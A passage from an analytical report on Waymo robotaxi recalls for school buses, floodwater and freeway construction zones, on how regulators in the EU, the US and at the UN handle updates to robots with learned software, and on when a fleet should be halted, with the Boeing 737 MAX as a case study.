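Better training and a clearer prompt would not prevent every mistake. A stronger safeguard would be to keep the car stationary while its sensors detect flashing red lights on a large vehicle, whatever the agent answers. Cars would then sometimes wait unnecessarily behind tow trucks and broken-down buses. NHTSA had already identified remote assistance as a possible weak point. Almost six weeks before the incident, it had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

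Two days after the wrong answer, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus, this one on a route for students with special needs. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). It later added a 25 March incident in which a car passed a bus while children were boarding. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency is also reviewing cases in Austin of Waymo cars driving past lowered railway crossing arms.

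### The recall query and Waymo's reply

NHTSA opened the recall query because most of the incidents it identified during its evaluation happened after Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The agency will also look for the causes of those later incidents.

Austin and Atlanta had together reported about 25 incidents by 20 November 2025, nearly all of them before Waymo finished the update. If NHTSA's total includes these, that majority must consist of about 25 or more later incidents. The public accounts from Austin describe fewer than ten later ones. Some of the others may be milder, because NHTSA's definition covers passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm, but most of the later incidents have apparently received no public attention.

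Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Police in Austin had recorded 24 violations in roughly the first five months of the 2025–26 school year, or about five a month. Schools were in session for about another five months between April and early November 2026, so at the old rate Waymo would have received about 25 citations. Zero is very unlikely to be luck, provided that Waymo drove about as much near school buses and the cameras kept working.

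But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and even the first known event of the regression led to no citation. The number of passes in Waymo's driving records would be more informative than the number of citations.

NHTSA's finding and Waymo's reply could both be correct, since the agency's notice gives no dates for the later incidents and all of them may have happened by March. In that case, the hotfix described in the recall was not enough, and a later change that Waymo hasn't publicly described stopped the failures. As of mid-November 2026 the query was still open, and the NTSB had not announced a probable cause.

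Waymo recalled 3,067 cars, which was every driverless car that had the faulty software in autumn 2025, but Reuters gives 2,895 for NHTSA's query into the recall. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) describes the 2,895 as all the cars that Waymo had updated by 17 November 2025, which conflicts with Waymo's recall report. Most likely, 172 of the recalled cars, about 6%, had left the fleet by the time NHTSA opened the query, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo appears to have confirmed this.

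### Flooded roads

The car that ended up in Salado Creek in April 2026 was on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's copy of recall report 26E026, the defect occurs only on faster roads, where a car may slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

Waymo imposed its same-day restriction by changing the cars' maps and tightening its weather controls to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This was an interim remedy, and Waymo was still developing the final one, according to the recall report of 6 May. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the final remedy.

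The restriction failed within weeks. In May, a storm in Atlanta stranded an empty Waymo car on a flooded street and held up several others. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how a 20-minute commute took one of the newspaper's staff two and a half hours. Her car got stuck in a flooded church parking lot, then drove into water at normal speed near Morehouse College. It finally stopped under a bridge, in the deeper of two flooded lanes. An agent had to reverse it out twice.

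Waymo said that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. A weather-based restriction only works if the company knows in time that the weather has changed. Waymo said that official alerts were one of several inputs, but the others evidently didn't give enough warning either. The company did not answer the newspaper's question about what its cars would do if a burst water main flooded a road on a dry day.

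The passenger's account also suggests a different failure from the one in San Antonio. If her car entered the water at normal speed, it probably hadn't recognised the water as a hazard, so a correction that made cars stop after detecting a flood would not have helped. The recall also covered only faster roads, which excludes a church parking lot.

Waymo paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio. It resumed in San Antonio in September, after a software update that Waymo says helps its cars detect floodwater better and adjust their routes, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). The update may be the final remedy, but no amended recall report confirming this appears to be public.

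Flooding caused problems again on 18 November 2026, when a storm hit San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and that Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the city. The early reports do not establish whether the cars stopped short of deep water or drove into it. If they stopped, the new software partly worked, and the remaining problem is what a car should do after stopping. Driving in would mean that the more basic failure had recurred.

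### Freeway construction zones

The freeway recall, 26E035, lists 13 incidents in just over five weeks, six in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to NHTSA's copy of the amended report, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The true number of incidents is probably higher, since Waymo's committee also considered "other events" that the report does not describe.

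In May, a passenger and his fiancée rode through a freeway construction zone in a Waymo robotaxi. He told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that the car sped up despite signs, lights and police in the distance, and that he thought they were going to die. Police chased the car until it left the freeway. No one is known to have been injured in this ride or the 13 listed incidents, but construction workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

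After the April incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information about planned closures and better ways to respond to them. These measures evidently didn't protect the cars in the Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found the root causes.

NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) shows that Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed the recall in June. The amended report of 2 July describes the finished software, which recognises construction zones better, prioritises them over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also gave remote agents more ways to help a car that enters a zone by mistake. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

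The failure came back in the autumn. Rivers counted 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, a similar pace to the 13 in the spring. More driving may account for some of them. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo enlarged its California service area in August, and it added freeway rides in Austin in September. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the update lowered the failure rate without knowing how many construction zones the cars passed correctly.

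Without waiting for that figure, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing two incidents. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone, and on 6 November, a car tried to overtake the rolling roadblock in San Francisco (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, but said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

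The recalled failure recurred in the first of those incidents, but the second is harder to classify. The June update improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles when the software detects that the car may be in a construction zone. A rolling roadblock on an open freeway doesn't meet that condition, so the update could have worked as intended without preventing the incident. The department now wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before it lifts the ban.

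In November Waymo also filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. So although the June recall formally has a final remedy, the company no longer treats the problem as solved.

### Comparing the three corrections

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause according to Waymo | New predictions triggered an older feature | The car slowed for water but did not stop | The software missed closures or gave other hazards priority |
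| First protective step | Hotfix, complete 56 days after the first known event | Restriction on the same day | Restriction after a review that began nine days after the first event |
| Final remedy in a public filing | Yes, December 2025 | None found | Yes, July 2026, followed by a new recall in November |
| Similar incidents afterwards | Yes, until at least March 2026 | Yes, in May and November 2026 | Yes, in May, October and November 2026 |
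| Best evidence that it now holds | No citations since March 2026, according to Waymo | Waymo's account of better detection, now in doubt | None while freeway rides are suspended |

Waymo acted fastest where a restriction disrupted its service least. Keeping cars off certain fast roads during heavy rain affects a small part of the service, whereas Austin's request would have removed the cars from the city for a third of every school day. Waymo might have found a compromise, such as routing cars away from bus stops while students were boarding, but nothing in the public record suggests that either side proposed one.

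The restrictions also failed for a different reason from the software corrections. A restriction can work without engineers understanding why the car erred, but somebody has to know when and where the danger is, and in Atlanta nobody knew in time. The school-bus hotfix and the June freeway update applied everywhere, but each addressed only the causes that engineers had identified. Other causes could still produce the same outcome, including one in Austin that involved a person in Michigan.

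The school-bus record has improved the most, possibly because Austin's bus cameras made failures easy to spot. No comparable system detects robotaxis in floodwater or behind construction cones, so outsiders learn of those failures mainly from passengers, bystanders and Waymo. NHTSA has not announced a query into the flood recall or the June freeway recall, and neither appears among the ten investigations it opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026.

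## Certifying a robot whose software keeps changing

Waymo needed no federal approval for the August 2025 release that caused its cars to pass stopped school buses, or for the hotfix that followed. A regulator that had to approve every version might have stopped the release, but it would probably also have delayed the hotfix. Certification developed around products that stay much the same after sale. A brake design may not change for years, whereas a robot with learned software can receive new parameters every few weeks, and the new version may behave differently from the one tested.

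### Three routes to market

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and that no federal regulation yet covers automated driving systems. A carmaker can therefore certify a robotaxi's brakes, lights and airbags without showing the federal regulator how well the software drives.

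In the EU, an authority has to test and approve a type of vehicle before its maker may sell it, which is called type approval. Makers have been able to apply for approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022, but only for a small number of each type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) gives the limit as 1,500 registrations per type per year across the EU. A fleet the size of Waymo's would take about three years to register as a single type.

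The same regulation allows unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. In one of its tests, examiners place the smallest person-like obstacle the car is supposed to detect behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. In another, something crosses the car's path at the last moment. The approval authority decides what counts as a pass. A fixed list of tests works better here than for a robotaxi, because a car park has far fewer unexpected situations than a city.

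UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, is built around the third route, the safety case. The first edition came out in 2020 and the third in 2023. The maker writes down a claim, such as that a warehouse robot will not injure people in the aisles, and divides it into smaller claims that each need evidence: the robot detects people in time, predicts their movements well enough and can brake before it reaches them. The standard lists topics that the maker must address or justify leaving out, but it sets no pass mark. An assessor independent of the developers checks the result.

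The maker also has to keep checking its claims once the robot is at work. Suppose the safety case assumes that the robot misjudges a person's position by more than half a metre in at most 1 of every 10,000 encounters. If the fleet's records show 3 in 10,000, the claim is false. The maker then has to change the robot or the safety case, even if the errors have hurt nobody.

A safety case can still be badly wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe. A robot maker with millions of trouble-free hours could easily make the same assumption about a new version of its software.

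### Hazards with nothing broken

An examiner who looks only for faults will miss many of the failures in robots with learned software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that arise even when every component works as its designers intended. The standard is for road vehicles, but its method would suit other robots too.

The standard describes such a hazard as a combination of a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition that exposes it. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can do. Uber's design in Tempe did not account for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk, which was a gap in the specification. The triggering condition was a woman walking her bicycle across the road.

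Engineers sort situations into four groups. For a warehouse robot, they might look like this:

| | Harmless with this robot | Hazardous with this robot |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the engineers | A person walks straight down an aisle | A person crouches behind a trolley |
| Unknown to the engineers | A person carries a mirror, and the robot copes | A person walks backwards pulling a cart, and the robot predicts the wrong direction |

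Engineers first address the known hazards by changing the design or shrinking the operating domain, then test whether the change worked. To find unknown hazards, they run the robot in varied real and simulated conditions and continue to monitor it after release. Each discovery moves a situation from the bottom right of the table to the top right, where engineers can address it. Nobody can find every unknown hazard, so the maker has to argue that the remaining risk is below a limit it set beforehand.

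Statisticians have a way to estimate how much is still undiscovered, called Good–Turing estimation. It uses the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

rate of new kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ hours observed

Suppose that in a million hours of work, a fleet has encountered 40 kinds of triggering condition, 10 of them only once. New kinds should then turn up about once every 100,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would encounter one about every ten days. If only four kinds have been seen exactly once after two million hours, the estimate falls to one every 500,000 hours. The formula assumes that each kind occurs at a steady rate and that engineers recognise a new kind when it happens. It also ignores severity, so a condition that causes a bruise counts the same as one that causes a death.

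Retraining can undo some of this progress. The new version may respond dangerously to a person carrying a mirror even if the old version responded safely, so the two million hours are weaker evidence about the new version than about the old one.

### When an update needs fresh approval

Suppose robots have been passing too close to people who crouch. Engineers use new recordings of people crouching to retrain the module that predicts where people will be in two seconds. Retraining changes the module's parameters but not the format of its inputs and outputs. A robotaxi, a warehouse robot and a surgical robot could all contain such a module, but the rules for updating it differ.

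| Rule | Change that calls for fresh approval | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or any unplanned change of purpose | In force, but the rules for high-risk AI built into products start on 2 August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | An unplanned change that adds risk and requires certain new protective measures | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
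| US predetermined change control plans | A significant change outside the agreed plan | In use, under a law of December 2022 |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects a vehicle's type approval | In force since 22 January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | A change to the approved type that the authority considers important enough | Adopted by vote, but not in force before about 30 January 2027 |

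### Substantial modification in EU law

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. A system that keeps learning in use can change without a new assessment, as long as the provider determined and documented the changes beforehand.

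The maker of a surgical robot would therefore benefit from describing future retraining at the start. Its evidence would then be the original plan, records of where the new data came from, and tests showing that the retrained module is still accurate and robust enough. Without a plan, the maker would have to judge whether the retraining "affects" compliance. That wording isn't limited to changes for the worse, so a cautious maker might seek a new assessment even for a clear improvement.

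Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the 2026 amendment postponed the start of the high-risk rules and clarified the grace period for systems that predate it. Those systems come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so a maker might put off a useful correction in case it brings an old robot under them.

The same word has a narrower meaning for most factory and warehouse robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, also applies it only to changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the machine's safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

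If the warehouse robot's maker planned to retrain the predictor, the update would fail the first condition, so it would not be a substantial modification. If a customer retrained it without the maker's involvement, the robot might start passing closer to people. That change would be a substantial modification only if the customer also had to add something like a light curtain wired into the safety controls. In both cases, a risk assessment comparing the robot before and after the change is the natural evidence. Baker McKenzie expects the new definitions to require people who modify machinery to assess the risk.

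This definition fits a factory that bolts a longer arm onto a robot better than one that installs new parameters, because a retrained predictor can make a robot more dangerous without creating a need for a new guard. In that case, the maker would still be responsible for selling a safe machine, but the rule on substantial modification would not require a second examination.

Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) gives 20 January 2027 as the date when the regulation becomes mandatory. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies.

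### Changes agreed in advance

American law lets a medical-device maker and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agree on the rules for a software update before anyone writes it. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in December 2022. The agency issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025.

A predetermined change control plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect each other. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

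For a surgical robot, the plan might allow retraining on new recordings from operating theatres, provided the cameras and outputs stay the same. The protocol could require test recordings from hospitals that supplied no training data. It could also set a limit on errors, such as requiring that fewer than 1 in 1,000 movements of a hand into the arm's path go unpredicted. To show this at 95% confidence, the maker would need about 3,000 independent test movements with no failures. The maker could also have to examine every severe case that the old version handled correctly and the new one fails.

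If the new version misses the limit, the maker can't relax the limit to release it. Adding a camera to solve the problem goes outside this plan and would probably require a new submission.

The plan's main strength is that it sets the limit before anyone sees the results, just as a maker should fix the stopping rule for a staged release in advance. Its main weakness is that someone has to foresee the change. A plan written for crouching assistants would not help if the robot next mistook a dark glove for a shadow and needed a new sensor. Experience with robots is also limited, because most of the AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised analyse medical images rather than control movement.

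### Updating a type-approved vehicle

The European Union requires carmakers to have a software update management system because an update to one system may affect others that an authority has already approved. The detailed rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). According to UL Solutions' *Software Update Management System (SUMS)*, the carmaker has to identify the vehicles that will receive an update, document their configuration, check that the update is compatible with it, and work out how the update affects other systems and the type approval.

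A software identification number represents the approved software in a particular system. itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that the maker must always be able to show which software versions each number covers. The maker must also assess whether each update, including any installed by cable in a workshop, is covered by the existing approval or requires an extension.

If the retrained predictor is part of an automated lane-keeping system, the maker would need records of the old and new versions, a list of the cars receiving the update, compatibility tests and a reasoned judgement about whether the retraining affects the system's approval. If it does, the maker has to go back to the authority; otherwise, the documented judgement is enough. Regulation 156 sets no minimum accuracy for a predictor, so a maker could follow the update procedure and still install a less accurate one.

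The procedure might catch a clash between modules, like the one at Waymo, because the maker has to look for effects on other systems. But engineers who did not expect the clash could honestly record that there was none.

Type approval was also designed mainly for cars leaving the factory. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) summarises a plan to add software identification and update rules to 13 UN regulations. The plan would let makers obtain separate software approvals for new cars and for cars already on the road. They could also extend an approval for registered cars after production had ended, which matters if a dangerous fault appears in an old model. UN experts discussed the plan at a meeting in September 2026 but did not adopt it there.

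### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two automated-driving regulations with the same technical requirements. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains why there are two. The Global Technical Regulation is for countries to write into their own law, whether they use self-certification or type approval. Regulation 185 is for type approval only, and countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals.

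A United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Connected Automated Driving had expected the rules to start about a month after the vote.

The vehicle has to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. But according to a UN meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both documents rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The maker has to run a safety management system throughout the vehicle's life, with regular internal and external audits. It also has to combine evidence from simulation, track tests and driving on real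 roads, and show that its simulator is credible.

After retraining a robotaxi's predictor, the maker would thus have to revisit every part of the safety case that relies on predictions. It would need to show that the new version handles crouching pedestrians better, that it still handles other pedestrians, and that the simulator represents crouching people realistically. UN type-approval rules normally require a maker to notify the authority of a change to an approved type. The authority then decides whether the existing approval covers the change or further tests are necessary. After release, the maker would monitor the cars and report serious events. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes draft guidance with reporting templates and thresholds for deciding which events are critical.

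Sidley points out that the Global Technical Regulation sets no numerical performance requirements. That makes it usable for very different vehicles, but two authorities could demand different amounts of evidence for the same retrained predictor. The difference matters more under mutual recognition, because an approval from the less demanding authority would also count in other countries. At a UN meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's provision on the competence of authorities also covered those that receive approvals granted elsewhere. The British representative answered that it covered only those that grant approvals.

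The United States voted for the global text but, in Sidley's view, will almost certainly not write it into American regulations. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft in January. In July it opened a separate consultation on voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases, remote assistance and driving through work zones, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. China has published a mandatory national standard for automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs says will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

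In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive proof that the technology works. That seems right, since no authority has yet used Regulation 185 to decide whether an update was safe.

### Factory robots and learned safety functions

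Industrial robots are easier to update under ISO 10218:2025 because protection comes largely from safety functions that apply whatever the control policy commands. These functions limit the arm's speed or force, or keep it a minimum distance from people.

One such function stops the arm if somebody comes too close. The method for calculating the distance assumes that a person may walk towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, unless the system measures their speed. If the arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.4 seconds to stop, the person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres in that time. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it reacts and, with steady braking, another 0.2 metres while it stops. With 0.2 metres added for measurement errors and outstretched hands, the arm has to start reacting when the person is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres away.

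If the predictor only helps the arm plan smoother movements, a wrong prediction may make the arm stop unnecessarily, but the 1.3-metre distance still protects the person. Engineers could retrain the predictor every week without changing the safety function. If the maker lets the predictor shorten the distance, a prediction that the person will stand still removes 0.8 metres, and the arm can keep working until the person is 0.5 metres away. A wrong prediction could then injure the person, so the predictor has become part of the safety function.

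The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess six categories of machinery, according to a European Parliament summary. One category is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another is machines with such systems built in. For the predictor that shortens the stopping distance, the maker would probably have to show an outside assessor how it chose the training data, how often the predictor wrongly expects someone to stand still, and what happens when it does.

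Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour and that its meaning is disputed. On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning while they work, which excludes a predictor that engineers retrain in the laboratory and then freeze. On a broad reading, it covers any safety function that got its behaviour from machine learning. The broad reading makes more sense for safety, because a person beside the arm faces the same danger whether the faulty parameters changed overnight in the factory or last month at the maker's office.

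KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that, under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will appear only in the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that makers should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission still has to write the new requirements, which are expected by August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company designing a learned safety function in late 2026 therefore can't know exactly what evidence it will need.

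The Machinery Regulation contains one provision aimed directly at recurrence. The Commission can move a category of machine onto the list for compulsory outside assessment if the category carries a serious risk and data shows that similar serious accidents keep happening. The Commission must also consider serious close calls. But member states only have to supply this data every five years, and a robot maker might release dozens of software versions in that time.

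### Humanoids and household robots

Separating a learned control policy from a simple safety function is harder in a humanoid, because cutting its power can make it fall. An ISO panel expects to publish a humanoid standard, ISO 25785-1, by mid-2028. It will cover industrial robots that must actively balance. Until then, makers can borrow from standards for other machines, but those give little help with a robot that must keep moving to stay upright. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

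Companies are already selling parts of a solution. Mint reports that Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about hazards and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. An Nvidia director said that the safety and working parts of the robot need to communicate often and in detail. Fort Robotics combines information from the robot with data from sensors mounted around the workplace. These systems could let a humanoid do more than a fixed stopping distance would, but the more a safety system interprets, the more likely its updates are to need the same testing as updates to the control policy. If the retrained predictor helps decide whether a humanoid should step away from a crouching person or stay still, testers have to check the prediction and the robot's balance together.

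Robots in homes may fall under yet another set of rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that EU laws on electrical or radio equipment already cover. A robot vacuum cleaner is fairly clearly a household appliance, but a humanoid that cooks and folds laundry is a less obvious case. Its maker would have to determine whether it counts as one before knowing which definition of a modification applied. ISO 25785-1 will not help with this, because it covers industrial use.

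### The price of checking every version

The case for strict recertification is that an update can break something that worked before, and its developers are badly placed to notice. An outside examiner also has no launch date to meet. Safety evidence from one version doesn't automatically apply to the next, so letting a maker decide that an update is minor means trusting the maker to judge whether the robot is still safe, which is what the approval is supposed to establish.

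Delaying a correction can also cause harm. Suppose a known defect causes five dangerous events a month and the maker has a correction ready. A two-month review by an authority would allow ten more events. Suppose also that 1 update in 20 introduces a new fault, which causes 20 dangerous events before the maker removes it, and that the review would catch half of these faults. The review then prevents 1/20 × 1/2 × 20 = 0.5 events on average. If the events are equally severe, reviewing this correction does 20 times as much harm as good.

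By contrast, waiting two months for an update that adds a feature or makes a robot faster causes no dangerous events, so the review prevents half an event without adding any. It makes sense to review routine releases strictly and urgent corrections quickly. Many regulators and makers do roughly the opposite, letting ordinary updates through and then examining the repair. With these figures, reviewing the urgent correction would be worthwhile only if events caused by the new fault were more than 20 times as severe as those caused by the old one.

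A restriction can remove most of the conflict by keeping the robots away from the dangerous situation during the review, so that the known defect does no harm. The robots provide less service in the meantime, which gives the maker a reason to supply good evidence promptly. This works only if the maker can recognise the situation in advance, and Waymo's weather restriction in Atlanta shows that this is sometimes not possible.

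Other compromises reduce the number of updates that need individual approval. A change control plan settles in advance what evidence updates will need, when nobody is under pressure to release one. Auditing a maker's safety management, as the UN rules require, lets an authority check how the maker makes safety decisions without repeating every test. Keeping safety functions simple and separate, as many factories do, allows frequent changes to the rest of the software. Robotaxis can make less use of this last approach, because a car that had to keep a fixed stopping distance from people could not drive at 40 mph through a city where they stand a metre from the kerb.

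All these arrangements can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a plan allows the share of hand movements that the predictor misses to rise by up to 0.1 percentage points with each update. After 20 updates, that share could be 2 percentage points higher than in the version the authority examined, although every update stayed within the plan. The maker should therefore compare each new version with both its predecessor and the originally approved version, using test recordings that no version has trained on.

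## Halting a fleet and sharing lessons between makers

After a severe failure, the rest of the fleet is usually still working and running the same software. The maker must decide, often before anyone knows the cause, whether those robots should keep working, avoid certain situations or stop altogether.

### Continue, restrict or stop

Deciding whether to halt a fleet means weighing the harm that the fault will probably do against the benefit that people lose while the robots are idle. The estimate of harm covers the period until there is good evidence that a correction works, which may come months after the maker installs it. For robotaxis, the lost benefit includes avoiding the crashes that human drivers would have on the same trips.

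Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 10 million miles a month. Human drivers would have 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles on those trips. Leaving aside one known fault, the robotaxis have 0.05, so running the fleet prevents (0.2 − 0.05) × 10 = 1.5 serious crashes a month. The fault sends cars into closed freeway lanes ten times a month, and one entry in 50 seriously injures or kills someone, which adds 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 serious crashes a month. A tenth of the miles are on freeways, so keeping the cars off freeways would give up a tenth of the benefit, or 0.15 prevented crashes a month.

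| Decision | Serious crashes from the fault, per month | Benefit lost, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Keep off freeways | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Stop the whole fleet | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Stopping everything is by far the worst choice in this example, because most of the trips it cancels don't involve closed lanes. All three totals grow with each month of repair, so their order stays the same even if a fix is promised within two weeks.

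The least certain figure is the one in 50, the share of entries that cause serious harm. Restricting is better than continuing if that share is more than about one in 67, and stopping is better than continuing if it is more than about one in seven. Waymo has stressed that its closed-lane incidents caused no injuries or collisions. But its cars had only 24 listed or reported incidents of this kind in 2026. Even if all 24 were harmless, the true rate of harm could be as high as 12%, or about one in eight, at 95% confidence.

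The benefit is uncertain too. If half the passengers would take a train or stay at home instead of travelling by car, the fleet prevents only (0.1 − 0.05) × 10 = 0.5 serious crashes a month. With other kinds of robot, the benefit may have little to do with safety. If a maker stops its kitchen robots from frying, customers lose only some convenience, so even a small risk of burns could justify the restriction. Withdrawing a surgical robot is harder to judge, because patients would have to wait or undergo a different procedure with its own risks.

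### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known decision to keep a fleet running after a fatal failure concerned the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a software function called MCAS, conventionally programmed rather than trained on data, that was designed to push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On the Lion Air flight that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

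On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for responding to this fault. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a software correction. By early December, FAA staff had estimated that without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

On 10 March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft on 11 March, and the United States did so on 13 March. The FAA did not clear the model to fly again until November 2020.

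The estimate of 15 crashes covered about 4,800 future aircraft over some 45 years. Spread evenly, that is 15 ÷ (4,800 × 45), or about 0.00007 crashes per aircraft per year. About 350 aircraft were in service, so the expected number of crashes in the 132 days between the two accidents was 0.00007 × 350 × 132/365, or about 0.009. On those figures, the FAA was accepting just under a 1% chance of another crash in that time while Boeing finished the correction.

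The estimate was probably much too low. At that rate, a fleet of that size would have about one crash every 40 years, but the 737 MAX had already had one in its first 17 months of service. A single crash is weak evidence about a rate, but the FAA also knew that the same Lion Air aircraft had had the same fault on its previous flight. Only one of the two crews had recovered, so the FAA had little basis for relying on pilots to cope.

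Grounding the aircraft would also have caused few deaths, if any. Airlines could have moved many passengers to older 737s, which did not have MCAS. The losses would have been mostly financial, so even a small chance of another crash was a good reason to ground the fleet.

### Stand-down rules and a points system

A stand-down takes robots out of some or all service until the maker meets certain conditions. When Austin's school district asked Waymo to stand down during school-bus hours, Waymo refused, making the decision on its own. Koopman suggests a more transparent process that involves people outside the company. He also points out that Waymo had milder options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking software to avoid the buses.

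Koopman would also like a system like the points system for human drivers, in which repeated dangerous behaviour would force a company to withdraw its cars or stop operating them in the situation where it occurs. He argues that a person who had illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, but he could find no state regulator that had imposed any consequences on Waymo.

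Licence points would have to be counted differently for a fleet. In California, a driver can lose their licence after four points in a year. In late 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, as much as 8,000 typical American drivers. If the whole fleet were allowed four points, it would lose its licence almost at once, even if it drove better than nearly all of those people. If it were allowed four points for every 13,000 miles, about what a typical American drives in a year, its limit would be 32,000 points a year, and 24 illegal passes of school buses would use up very little of it.

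A better rule might count how often a specific dangerous act recurs after the maker says it is fixed. For example, a third recurrence could automatically bar the fleet from the situation in which the act occurs. Waymo's cars had at least eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after the June fix, so this rule would have taken them off freeways before California's ban of 11 November.

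The rule should also state what would end the stand-down. If the old software entered one closed lane in every 1,000 it encountered, the maker might need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, with a safety driver aboard. Someone other than the maker has to be able to count the failures, or the rule would reward companies for not looking for them. Koopman suggests school districts consider fitting buses with enforcement cameras when robotaxis arrive. He says only 2% of human offenders in Austin repeat the violation.

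### Fleet averages compared with human drivers

The usual reply to such proposals is that a fleet safer than human drivers saves lives even while engineers are repairing it. For example, a reader asked in a comment on Koopman's article whether many fewer deaths and injuries overall would be worth some poor performance in rare situations. The reader added that almost everyone commits ten or more moving violations a day.

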